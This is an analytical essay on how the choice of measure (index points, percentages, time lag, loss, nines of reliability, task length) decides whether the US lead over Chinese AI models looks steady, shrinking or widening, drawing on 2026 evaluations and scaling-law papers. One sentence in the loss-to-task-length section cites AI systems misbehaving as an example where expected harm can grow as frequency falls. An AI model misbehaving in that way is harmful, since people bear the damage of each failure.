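# How the choice of measure decides whether the US lead over China in AI looks constant, shrinking or widening

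## The disagreement over the US lead, and the terms needed to follow it

The most capable artificial intelligence models come mainly from companies in the United States and China, and by most measures the American models have been ahead since 2023. Government institutes, research groups and investment analysts try to measure the lead. Their estimates matter particularly to the US government, which restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China partly to stay ahead. In 2026 the published estimates differed on how large the lead was and whether it was shrinking.

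### The figures published in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field published in April, says the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" by March, when the best US model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

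The press figures moved faster. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to TNW's July article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By 9 October they put it at around 3%, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented as the lowest on record. Then on 27 November the technology site Tom's Hardware ran a headline suggesting that the gap could widen. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". This last figure is a forecast, so it does not strictly contradict the others, but a reader skimming headlines would be unlikely to notice the difference.

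Within a week, a single model drew almost the full range of views on the US lead. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates of a six to 12 month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed that China had caught up, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking tasks. Chris McGuire took that assessment to mean a lag of roughly six months in cyber capabilities, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations.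 The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed to a preliminary, unofficial score that put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which would make it a good model that arrived about when expected.

Some of these numbers can't be compared, even though they are all percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence reported an average gap of 10% to 15% over the year before June, a period that includes the month in which Stanford HAI found a gap of 2.7%. The October article in China Daily gives 3% as a record low but also reports 2.7% for the previous March, so the two figures cannot be percentages of the same thing.

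### Frontier models and benchmarks

A country's frontier is the set of its most capable models at a given date. Unless otherwise noted, this includes only models released to the public, since outsiders can seldom test those that developers keep private. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Customers mostly use the leading US models through the developer's own service.

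The gap between the US and Chinese frontiers changes in jumps, because each frontier moves when a developer releases a model. Axios reported that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the US frontier "just weeks ago", and that OpenAI and Anthropic already had successors on the way. An estimate of the US lead will therefore tend to be smaller the day after a Chinese release than the day after an American one.

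Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice science questions that PhD-level experts wrote and checked. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. When CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek trailed by six percentage points on GPQA-Diamond (90% to 96%) and by 34 on PortBench (44% to 78%).

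Because little can be concluded from any single test, several groups combine many tests into one score. CAISI does this with 16 benchmarks. The best-known public version is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale for comparing models over time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it.

### Compute, and what export controls do to it

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later.

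The compute ratio is the leader's figure divided by the follower's, here roughly 16. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and a different pair of models from 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, gives a ratio of about 33, based on two speculative estimates.

Raw compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about five times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and yet it scores 126 on Epoch AI's index where the Chinese model scores 145. In the two and a half years between them, developers learned to get far more out of each operation. To allow for this, researchers speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If C stands for training compute and A for those gains, then the US advantage in effective compute is

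(C_US ÷ C_China) × (A_US ÷ A_China).

Suppose that US developers use 16 times the compute, but Chinese methods get twice as much out of each operation. The advantage in effective compute is then 16 × ½, or 8. (The factor of two is invented for the example; nobody has a firm value for it.)

US export controls limit China's C. Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the US government can refuse it. Developers who cannot get those chips have to use fewer or weaker ones, so they must train smaller models, wait longer for each training run, or run fewer experiments beforehand. As long as American companies can still buy the chips freely, the ratio of US to Chinese compute should rise.

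Chinese companies have got around US chip restrictions by obtaining Nvidia chips through what Axios describes as extensive smuggling networks, and by renting computing power in data centres outside China. New US rules restrict this renting. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

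Another route raises A without changing C. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, gaining some of the stronger model's abilities without using all the compute behind it. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of doing this with millions of exchanges. A Reuters report of 17 November, Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), warned that the practice could undercut the chip controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their defences against it.

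So the controls affect the compute ratio fairly directly, but affect what Chinese models can do only indirectly. The edition of the AI Index that described the performance gap as closed also counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country (MeriTalk, 2026). The US may have both a large lead in compute and a small lead in performance. Whether the two are consistent depends on how one estimates the capability gained from extra compute and how one measures that capability.

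### Three choices behind "is the gap growing?"

People who ask whether the gap is growing usually don't say what they are measuring, on what scale, or whether they are comparing scores or dates.

The choice of tasks alone can change the estimate of how far a model trails by half a year. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

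The size of the lead also depends on the type of task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed similarly to a US model from December overall and to one from February on cyber tasks, which puts it six months behind overall but four months behind on cyber tasks. K3 seems to show the opposite pattern. It beat the top US models at web page design and other front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

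It also matters whose models are compared. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, a figure repeated in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap between open and closed models overlaps a good deal with the gap between China and the United States, but is not the same.

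The same test results can also be reported on different scales, such as the percentage of correct answers, points on a rating, or the length of job a model can finish. Someone with a different purpose might convert them into money or military advantage. Some of these scales have a maximum, such as 100% of answers correct, and others have none. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is a gap of 39 points between two ratings of around 1,500, expressed as a percentage. That gap was much smaller than in 2023 but several times larger than a year earlier, in February 2025, when it was 5 points, or 0.4%. Calling it "effectively closed" is a judgement about how much 39 points matter.

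The remaining choice is whether to measure the US lead in capability or in time. CAISI plots capability against date, with the US frontier as one rising line and the Chinese frontier as another below it. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so the score gap was 460 points. The time lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time between the two countries reaching the same level of capability. The US frontier had been near DeepSeek V4 Pro's level when GPT-5 came out, so the time lag was eight months.

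The score gap and the time lag describe the same pair of lines, and the score gap equals the points the leader has gained during the lag. If US progress speeds up and China stays eight months behind, the gap in points grows every month, even though China has not slowed down. If US progress levels off on the chosen scale, the gap in points shrinks while China remains eight months behind. Similarly, two sisters born two years apart differ obviously in height when they are small but may be the same height at thirty, although the difference in their ages has not changed.

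The horizontal reading can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. CAISI's figure of eight months is a backward-looking lag, the time since the United States was where China is now. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach the current US level, and any figure for it is a forecast. The two lags are equal only if China covers that ground as fast as the United States did, which tighter chip controls are meant to prevent.

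### Why people argue over the trend

Both sides of the argument about export controls often cite the same trend as evidence. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked US policymakers for tighter controls in July, telling them that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. A narrowing gap can also support the view that the controls do not work. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese labs catching up with less computing power by being more efficient. If that is right, they may have learned to do without the chips because the US withheld them. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

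A steady lag is just as hard to interpret. Opponents of the controls can say that they have failed to lengthen it, while supporters can say that it would have disappeared without them. Neither side can observe what Chinese labs would have built with free access to chips. The late-November reports of delay give supporters something more concrete. The new rules and the distillation blocks are holding up flagship releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But a late release does not by itself show how far apart the US and Chinese models will be when it comes.

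In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how the gap would behave if US companies slowed down, which they favour because it would leave more time for safety work. They therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets out of the United States through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation. A seven-month lag would shrink during a US pause if China relied mostly on its own resources, but might not if it relied mostly on copying, because it would have less and less new work to copy.

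## Why changing the scale can reverse the trend

To tell whether the US lead is growing, we subtract the Chinese score from the American one on two dates and compare the gaps. This comparison is valid only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale, whereas a ranking requires only that better models score higher. For most AI scores, nobody has shown that points are equal in this way.

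### Order, distance and zero

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorting them by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have finished a step or a whole minute behind the winner. Any relabeling that keeps the order preserves all the information, so places 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 2 and 100. We can therefore conclude from ordinal scores that the United States is ahead of China, but not that it is far ahead or that its lead has grown.

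On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. With interval scores, one could say that the US lead had halved, but not that the best US model was 5% better than the best Chinese one.

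A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only change that doesn't distort the measurements is a change of unit. Money, length and training compute are measured on ratio scales. It therefore makes sense to say that GPT-5 took 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, whatever the unit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, so a percentage lead on it depends on where Epoch AI set the scale. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch chose to give 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. On that scale GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35 points, is 5% ahead of Kimi K2.6, with 151.60. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the lead between the same two models would be 15%. Stanford HAI's 2.7% has the same problem because it is a percentage of a rating.

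Differences in index points are safer than percentages, but they still assume that every point is the same size. Epoch AI, which calls the scale "abstract", makes the points equal in one sense by fitting the scale with a formula in which each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. But a statistician could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the formula to match, and predict every benchmark result just as well. The test results therefore determine the order of the models, within a margin of error, but not how far apart they are.

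The same is true of most AI scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers often choose a measure because it ranks models accurately, and typically don't require the distances between scores to mean anything in particular.

### One set of scores, four trends

Two dates make a convenient example because the US lead in Epoch AI's index, using scores from late May 2026, was almost the same on both. It was 7.73 points on 11 December 2025 and 7.75 on 23 April 2026. On the first date, the best US model was GPT-5.2 Pro, released that day, with 154.19 points, and the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.46. On the second, the best US model was GPT-5.5 Pro, also released that day, with 159.35, and the best Chinese model was Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier, with 151.60.

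| Measure of the gap | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 7.73 | 7.75 | steady |
| Correct answers on a hypothetical test | 37 percentage points | 29 percentage points | narrowing |
| Hypothetical value to users | 1.2 units | 2.4 units | widening |
| Backward-looking lag | 7.5 months | 5 months | narrowing |

The two dates are comparable because each is the day of an American release. The day before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the April gap was only 6.1 points.

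DeepSeek V4 Pro was released on 24 April, one day too late for the table, but it would not have changed the best Chinese score. Epoch AI had not yet scored it in May. It has since given the model 149.73 in one estimate and 149.24 in its 1 September scores. Kimi K2.6 has 151.00 in the 1 September scores.

For the second row, suppose that a model with an index score of x answers each question on some test correctly with probability

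1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2 × (x − 150))).

On an invented test, a model with 150 index points gets half the questions right, and every five points multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. This means the natural log of the odds rises by 0.2 per point, which is a realistic rate. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 27% when Epoch had them 5.4 index points apart, which gives a rate of about 0.22.

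Between December and April, the best Chinese score on the hypothetical test rises from 33% to 58%, and the best US score rises from 70% to 87%. The gap shrinks from 37 to 29 percentage points because the US developers had less left to gain.

The third row shows what happens if a model's value to its users instead doubles with every five points. If a model with 150 points is worth one unit, the best US model goes from 1.79 units to 3.66 and the best Chinese model from 0.61 to 1.25. The difference between them doubles, but the ratio stays at 2.9, so someone who prefers ratios could use the same invented values to report a steady lead.

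The lag is calculated from release dates. OpenAI's o3 reached the level of DeepSeek-V3.2 seven and a half months before the Chinese model came out, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the level of Kimi K2.6 five months before. The lag depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so rescaling the points does not affect it.

Epoch re-estimates the index over time, and the gap in points did not stay steady. By September the same four models had scores of 155.07, 146.47, 161.71 and 151.00. On these scores the gap in points widens from 8.6 to 10.7, while the gap on the hypothetical test still narrows, from 40 percentage points to 36. The September estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro has a 90% confidence interval about six points wide, so a two-point change in either direction is weak evidence of a trend.

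### The span test

At each date, the gap covers a range of scores, from the follower's to the leader's. If one date's range lies inside the other's, the inner range is the smaller gap on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, so changing between these scales can't reverse the trend. If neither range lies inside the other, the gap widens on some of these scales and narrows on others.

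To prove this, let F₁ and L₁ be the follower's and leader's scores on the earlier date, and F₂ and L₂ their scores on the later one. Let g be any rescaling that always gives higher scores higher numbers. The gaps after rescaling are g(L₁) − g(F₁) and g(L₂) − g(F₂).

If the later span lies inside the earlier one, then F₂ ≥ F₁ and L₂ ≤ L₁. Because g preserves order, g(F₂) ≥ g(F₁) and g(L₂) ≤ g(L₁). The later gap, g(L₂) − g(F₂), is therefore smaller than the earlier gap, g(L₁) − g(F₁), unless the two spans are identical, in which case the gaps are equal. By the same reasoning, the gap has widened if the earlier span lies inside the later one.

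Now suppose that neither span lies inside the other. Both ends must then have moved in the same direction, say upwards. The change in the rescaled gap is

[g(L₂) − g(L₁)] − [g(F₂) − g(F₁)],

or the leader's progress minus the follower's. If the follower has climbed past the leader's old position, part of the scale counts in both brackets and cancels out. This leaves a stretch at the top that only the leader covered and a stretch at the bottom that only the follower covered. The two stretches don't overlap, so one can lengthen either of them by any amount without disturbing the order. If one lengthens the top stretch enough, the gap widens. If one lengthens the bottom stretch enough, it narrows.

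In the May scores, the US frontier rose 5.16 points, from 154.19 to 159.35, and the Chinese frontier rose 5.14 points, from 146.46 to 151.60. So the first three rows of the table differ only in whether about five points at the top count for more than, less than or the same as about five points lower down.

### Why steady progress leaves the direction open

Within a single set of scores, a country's frontier never falls. The span between the two countries' frontiers at one date can therefore lie inside the span at another date only if one of the frontiers didn't move between those dates. Over any period in which both countries improved on their best model, the gap widened on some scales and narrowed on others.

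The effect of a single release is clearer, because only one frontier moves. In the September scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max raised the best Chinese score from 151.00 to 153.55 on 19 May, and the gap narrowed on every scale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the gap widened on every scale. Kimi K3 narrowed it again on every scale on 16 July, so the commentators who wrote that week that its release had reduced the US lead were right. Whether the lead was smaller than in the winter depends on the scale.

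| September scores | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US model | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 |
| Best Chinese model | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.47 | Kimi K2.6, 151.00 | Kimi K3, 157.33 |
| Gap in index points | 8.6 | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Gap on the hypothetical test | 40 percentage points | 36 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
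| Gap in hypothetical value | 1.4 units | 3.9 units | 2.9 units |

Between December and July, the gap shrank by 40% in index points and by more than two thirds on the hypothetical test, but it doubled in hypothetical value. By July the best Chinese model was better than the best US model of December, but the remaining gap was in a part of the scale where each point is assumed to be worth a great deal.

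Between April and July, the US frontier rose by 0.77 points and the Chinese frontier by 6.33. The gap would have widened only if a point in the range the US covered were worth more than eight times as much as a point in the range China covered. That would require the value of a point to double about every two and a half points, which seems extreme. So although the span test doesn't settle the direction, it is fairly safe to say the gap narrowed over those months.

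The trend from December to April is much less clear. The US frontier rose by 6.64 points and the Chinese frontier by 4.53, but the gap still narrowed if the lower points are worth about one and a half times as much as the higher ones. The hypothetical test is an ordinary scale of this kind.

Analysts who can't commit to an exact scale may still be willing to say whether extra points become more or less valuable as scores rise. If each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before, the gap widens whenever the leader gains more points than the follower, so by the September scores the US lead grew between December and April. If each extra point is worth no more than the one before, the gap narrows whenever the follower gains more points, so by the same scores the lead shrank between April and July.

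The trend would be easier to judge if US companies released nothing better for a year. The best US model's score would stay the same, so any improvement in the best Chinese model would narrow the gap on every scale.

### The same problem in schools, hospitals and pay packets

Researchers in other fields met this problem well before anyone compared AI models. Several studies had found that Black children in the United States start school somewhat behind white children in reading and fall further behind in the first few years. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang tested how much of this pattern depended on the scale. They rescaled the reading scores from two large surveys in ways that kept every child in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in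 the other. Bond and Lang concluded that all of the growth up to first grade probably reflected decisions about scaling.

Schoolchildren's reading scores are prone to this kind of reversal because nearly all children learn to read. Both groups move up the scale, as both countries do in AI, so the gap between them falls on a higher part of the scale at age eight than at age five.

Andrew Ho, who studies educational measurement, has worked on ways to compare gaps using only the order of the scores. One is to calculate how often a randomly chosen pupil from the higher-scoring group does better than a randomly chosen pupil from the other group. A result of 50% means that neither group has the advantage. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this percentage as long as their order stays the same. Ho also showed that the gap in pass rates is a poor substitute, because its trend can depend on where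 officials set the pass mark.

Ho's method can't be applied directly to the AI frontier, because each country has only one best model and the American one has always scored higher. A rough equivalent is to count the US models that outscore the best Chinese one. In Epoch's September scores, 11 US models did on 11 December and 15 did on 23 April. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this count, but it also rises when American companies release more versions of similar models, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of capability.

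In public health, the dispute is usually over whether to use absolute or relative differences. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2002 that deaths among white infants had fallen from 10.9 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 5.7 in 2000, while deaths among Black infants had fallen from 22.2 to about 14. The difference shrank from about 11 deaths per 1,000 to about 8, but the ratio grew from 2.0 to 2.5. Deaths per 1,000 fell by more among Black infants, but by a larger percentage among white infants. The two measures can disagree because neither group's range of death rates over the period lies inside the other's. The World Health Organization advises countries to report both.

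Economists have the same argument about incomes. In 1976, Serge-Christophe Kolm wrote about the settlement that ended the French general strike of 1968. It raised all pay by 13%. By his account, labourers on £80 a month got about £10 more and executives on £800 got about £100 more. The ratio of their incomes stayed the same, but the radicals who had started the protests felt cheated because, to them, the gap had grown. Both sides knew what everyone earned, so better data would not have settled the disagreement.

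### Choosing a scale for a purpose

Because the direction of the trend can depend on the scale, statements about a growing or shrinking lead may be meaningless when the gap is measured in points that nobody has connected to anything outside the tests. They become meaningful once people say what they want the capability for, because the purpose limits which scales make sense.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the AI can finish with a tolerable error rate. Both prefer the better model. But the share of work that is correct can't exceed 100%, so over time the difference between a leading model and a cheaper one matters less and less to the first engineer. Job length has no such limit, so the difference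 can keep mattering to the second. The two engineers could therefore report different trends in the gap, and both could be right about their own work.

Bond and Lang later tried this approach on the reading scores in *The Black–White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K–7* (2018). They replaced each score with the amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed, which gave the gap a clear meaning as a difference in expected years of schooling. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, whereas the original scores had shown it growing quickly in the early years.

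Bond and Lang could use such a scale only because one of their surveys had followed the children into adulthood. There is no comparable record of what an extra point on an AI index leads to. An estimate in dollars or successful cyberattacks would rely on evidence that is still limited, and the link between scores and results could change as people learn to use the models.

Even purpose-built scales may show different trends. An official who wants to know whether Chinese companies will win customers from American ones needs a different scale from an official who wants to know whether a Chinese model could help to shut down a power grid. They may get opposite answers from the same set of models, and both answers could be correct. But they should each choose a scale before looking at the trends, the same precaution CAISI took by committing to its benchmarks beforehand.

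## Loss, error rates and task length under a compute advantage

Suppose US companies always train with ten times as much effective compute as Chinese companies, and both scale up at the same rate. The US lead then shrinks, holds steady or grows, depending on the measure. Two groups of researchers at MIT have worked out what happens when the compute advantage itself keeps growing, and the answer again depends on the measure.

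### A constant tenfold advantage

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is its average error when it does this on text held back from training, so lower is better. Some loss would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, known as the reducible loss, falls in a regular way as effective compute C rises:

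L = A × C^(−α).

(A is now a constant. It no longer stands for the gains from better algorithms, which C already includes.) A widely used estimate of α, from the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling study, is about 0.154. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying effective compute by 2^(1/0.154), or about 90.

Let the leader have k times the follower's compute. The follower's loss is A × C^(−α) and the leader's is A × (kC)^(−α), so the difference between them is

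A × C^(−α) × (1 − k^(−α)).

The last factor never changes, while C^(−α) falls towards zero as both countries scale up. The gap in loss therefore disappears.

If we compare the logarithms of the losses instead, the difference is α × log k, which stays the same as C grows.

If a measure rises as a power of compute, B × C^β with β above zero, the gap is B × C^β × (k^β − 1), which grows without limit as C increases.

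With k = 10 and α = 0.154, the follower's loss is always 1.43 times the leader's. The table shows what happens when both multiply their compute by 90.

| Measure | Before (leader, follower) | After (leader, follower) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.25, 0.36 | halves, from 0.21 to 0.11 |
| Ratio of the losses | 1.43 | 1.43 | unchanged |
| Length of task completed | 10 hours, 7 hours | 20 hours, 14 hours | doubles, from 3 hours to 6 |

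Both models have improved, and neither pair of losses lies inside the other, so by the span test the choice of scale could determine the trend. The last row assumes that the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its loss. The simple argument for this assumption is only partly right.

### From loss to errors, nines and hours

Fogelson and colleagues start from the fact that a model's reducible loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, so a loss of L means a probability of e^(−L) of getting one token right. If an answer takes T tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, this is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate is about LT. Halving the loss then halves the error rate, and takes about 90 times the compute.

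Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the base-10 logarithm of one divided by the error rate, so it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each extra nine takes about three million times as much compute, since 10^(1/0.154) is about 3.1 million. A leader with ten times the compute is always 0.154 of a nine ahead. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, the number of nines has no upper limit.

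Task length comes from asking how many steps a model can take before it probably goes wrong. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the rest, a model completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. For even odds of success,

n = log(0.5) ÷ log(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε.

A model that fails on 1% of steps has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it fails on only 0.1% of steps, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

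The error rate, the number of nines and the task length are three ways of writing the same number, and each gives a different trend. Which one matters depends on how people use the AI, as with the two software engineers, and on how much damage a failure does. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of AI systems misbehaving. The frequency of misbehaviour can't exceed 100%, but if more capable models do more damage each time, the expected harm has no such limit and may grow even while the frequency falls.

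### When the advantage keeps growing

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, consider a much more unequal race. A follower spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts with the same $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 annually. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold.

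By their formula, the gap in loss rises from zero to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the follower. By year ten it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The gap shrinks because the leader gets close to the minimum possible loss first and has little left to gain, while better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the follower's loss.

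The timing of the peak depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap peaks nine or ten years after the start instead of three, but it still closes eventually.

Few people have an intuition for a 0.09 gap in loss, so Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The amount of text is inversely proportional to the gap in loss. On their figures, it is about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. By this measure the models become harder to tell apart, although 220 tokens is still only the length of a long paragraph.

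Gundlach and co-authors conclude that models built on small budgets will come to rival the best. Gundlach and two of those co-authors later showed, with Fogelson and Brown, that this depends on the measure. They consider any measure that is smooth and never falls as effective compute rises. The leader and follower both start with compute C₀, and after t years the leader has b^t × C₀ and the follower has a^t × C₀, where b > a > 1. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower shrinks to zero for every such a, b and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise. The gap on a mighty measure need not widen, since it can also settle at a nonzero constant.

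Their theorem on bounded measures is that every measure with a ceiling is meek. As compute grows without limit, a measure that never falls and has a ceiling must approach some highest level. The follower's compute also grows without limit, only more slowly, so both models approach the same level and the difference between them goes to zero. The argument applies to percentages of correct answers and to loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling. It also applies when the follower increases its spending, as Chinese companies do, as long as the leader's effective compute grows faster.

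A measure without a ceiling is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and mighty if it grows at least as fast. Log log C has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations increases it by about 1%.

To see where this line comes from, take logarithms of both countries' compute. The leader's is t × log b plus a constant, and the follower's is t × log a plus the same constant. Over time the leader's logarithm becomes a fixed multiple of the follower's, log b ÷ log a. Taking logarithms again turns a fixed multiple into a fixed distance. If we plot the measure against log log C, the leader is therefore always about the same distance to the right of the follower. The gap in the measure is that distance times the average slope between them, so it vanishes only if the curve flattens out completely, which means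 that the measure grows more slowly than log log C. (The theorem assumes that the slope eventually only rises or only falls. This excludes measures that keep jumping after ever longer pauses.)

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures are still meek if both countries' compute grows as a power of time, such as t³ against t², rather than exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

If the leader always has k times the follower's compute, its lead in log C, where C is compute, is always log k, so no second logarithm is needed to make the gap constant. If a measure grows more slowly than log C, the gap on that measure shrinks toward zero as compute grows.

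| Measure | Gap if the compute ratio is constant | Gap if the ratio grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | shrinks to zero | rises, then shrinks to zero |
| A measure that rises as log log C | shrinks to zero | settles at a constant |
| Nines of reliability | constant | widens without limit |
| Task length, as a power of C | widens without limit | widens without limit |

When capability is measured by loss or task length, the long-run trend in the US lead is the same whether its compute advantage is stable or growing. The lead measured in nines grows if the compute advantage is growing, but not if it is stable.

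### The same two models on METR's tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, which took from one second to 30 hours, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here means the time a human professional needs, and the AI is often much quicker. Between 2019 and early 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months.

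Fogelson and colleagues use this trend to compare a leader with a follower on a fixed budget. Both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon then doubles every seven months, passing one hour when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The follower takes the same path more slowly. With slightly different growth rates from those in the earlier paper, its effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year and the leader's 11.4-fold, so its speed relative to the leader is

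ρ = log 3.8 ÷ log 11.4 ≈ 0.55.

After two years, the follower is where the leader was after 1.1 years. The figures below are also based on the assumption, in line with METR's results, that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Measure | Year 2 (leader, follower) | Gap | Year 4 (leader, follower) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
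| 50% time horizon | 64 min, 22 min | 42 min | 686 min, 80 min | 605 min |
| Success on 4-minute tasks | 92%, 81% | 10 points | 99%, 93% | 6 points |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 51%, 29% | 22 points | 89%, 56% | 33 points |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 24%, 11% | 13 points | 71%, 28% | 43 points |

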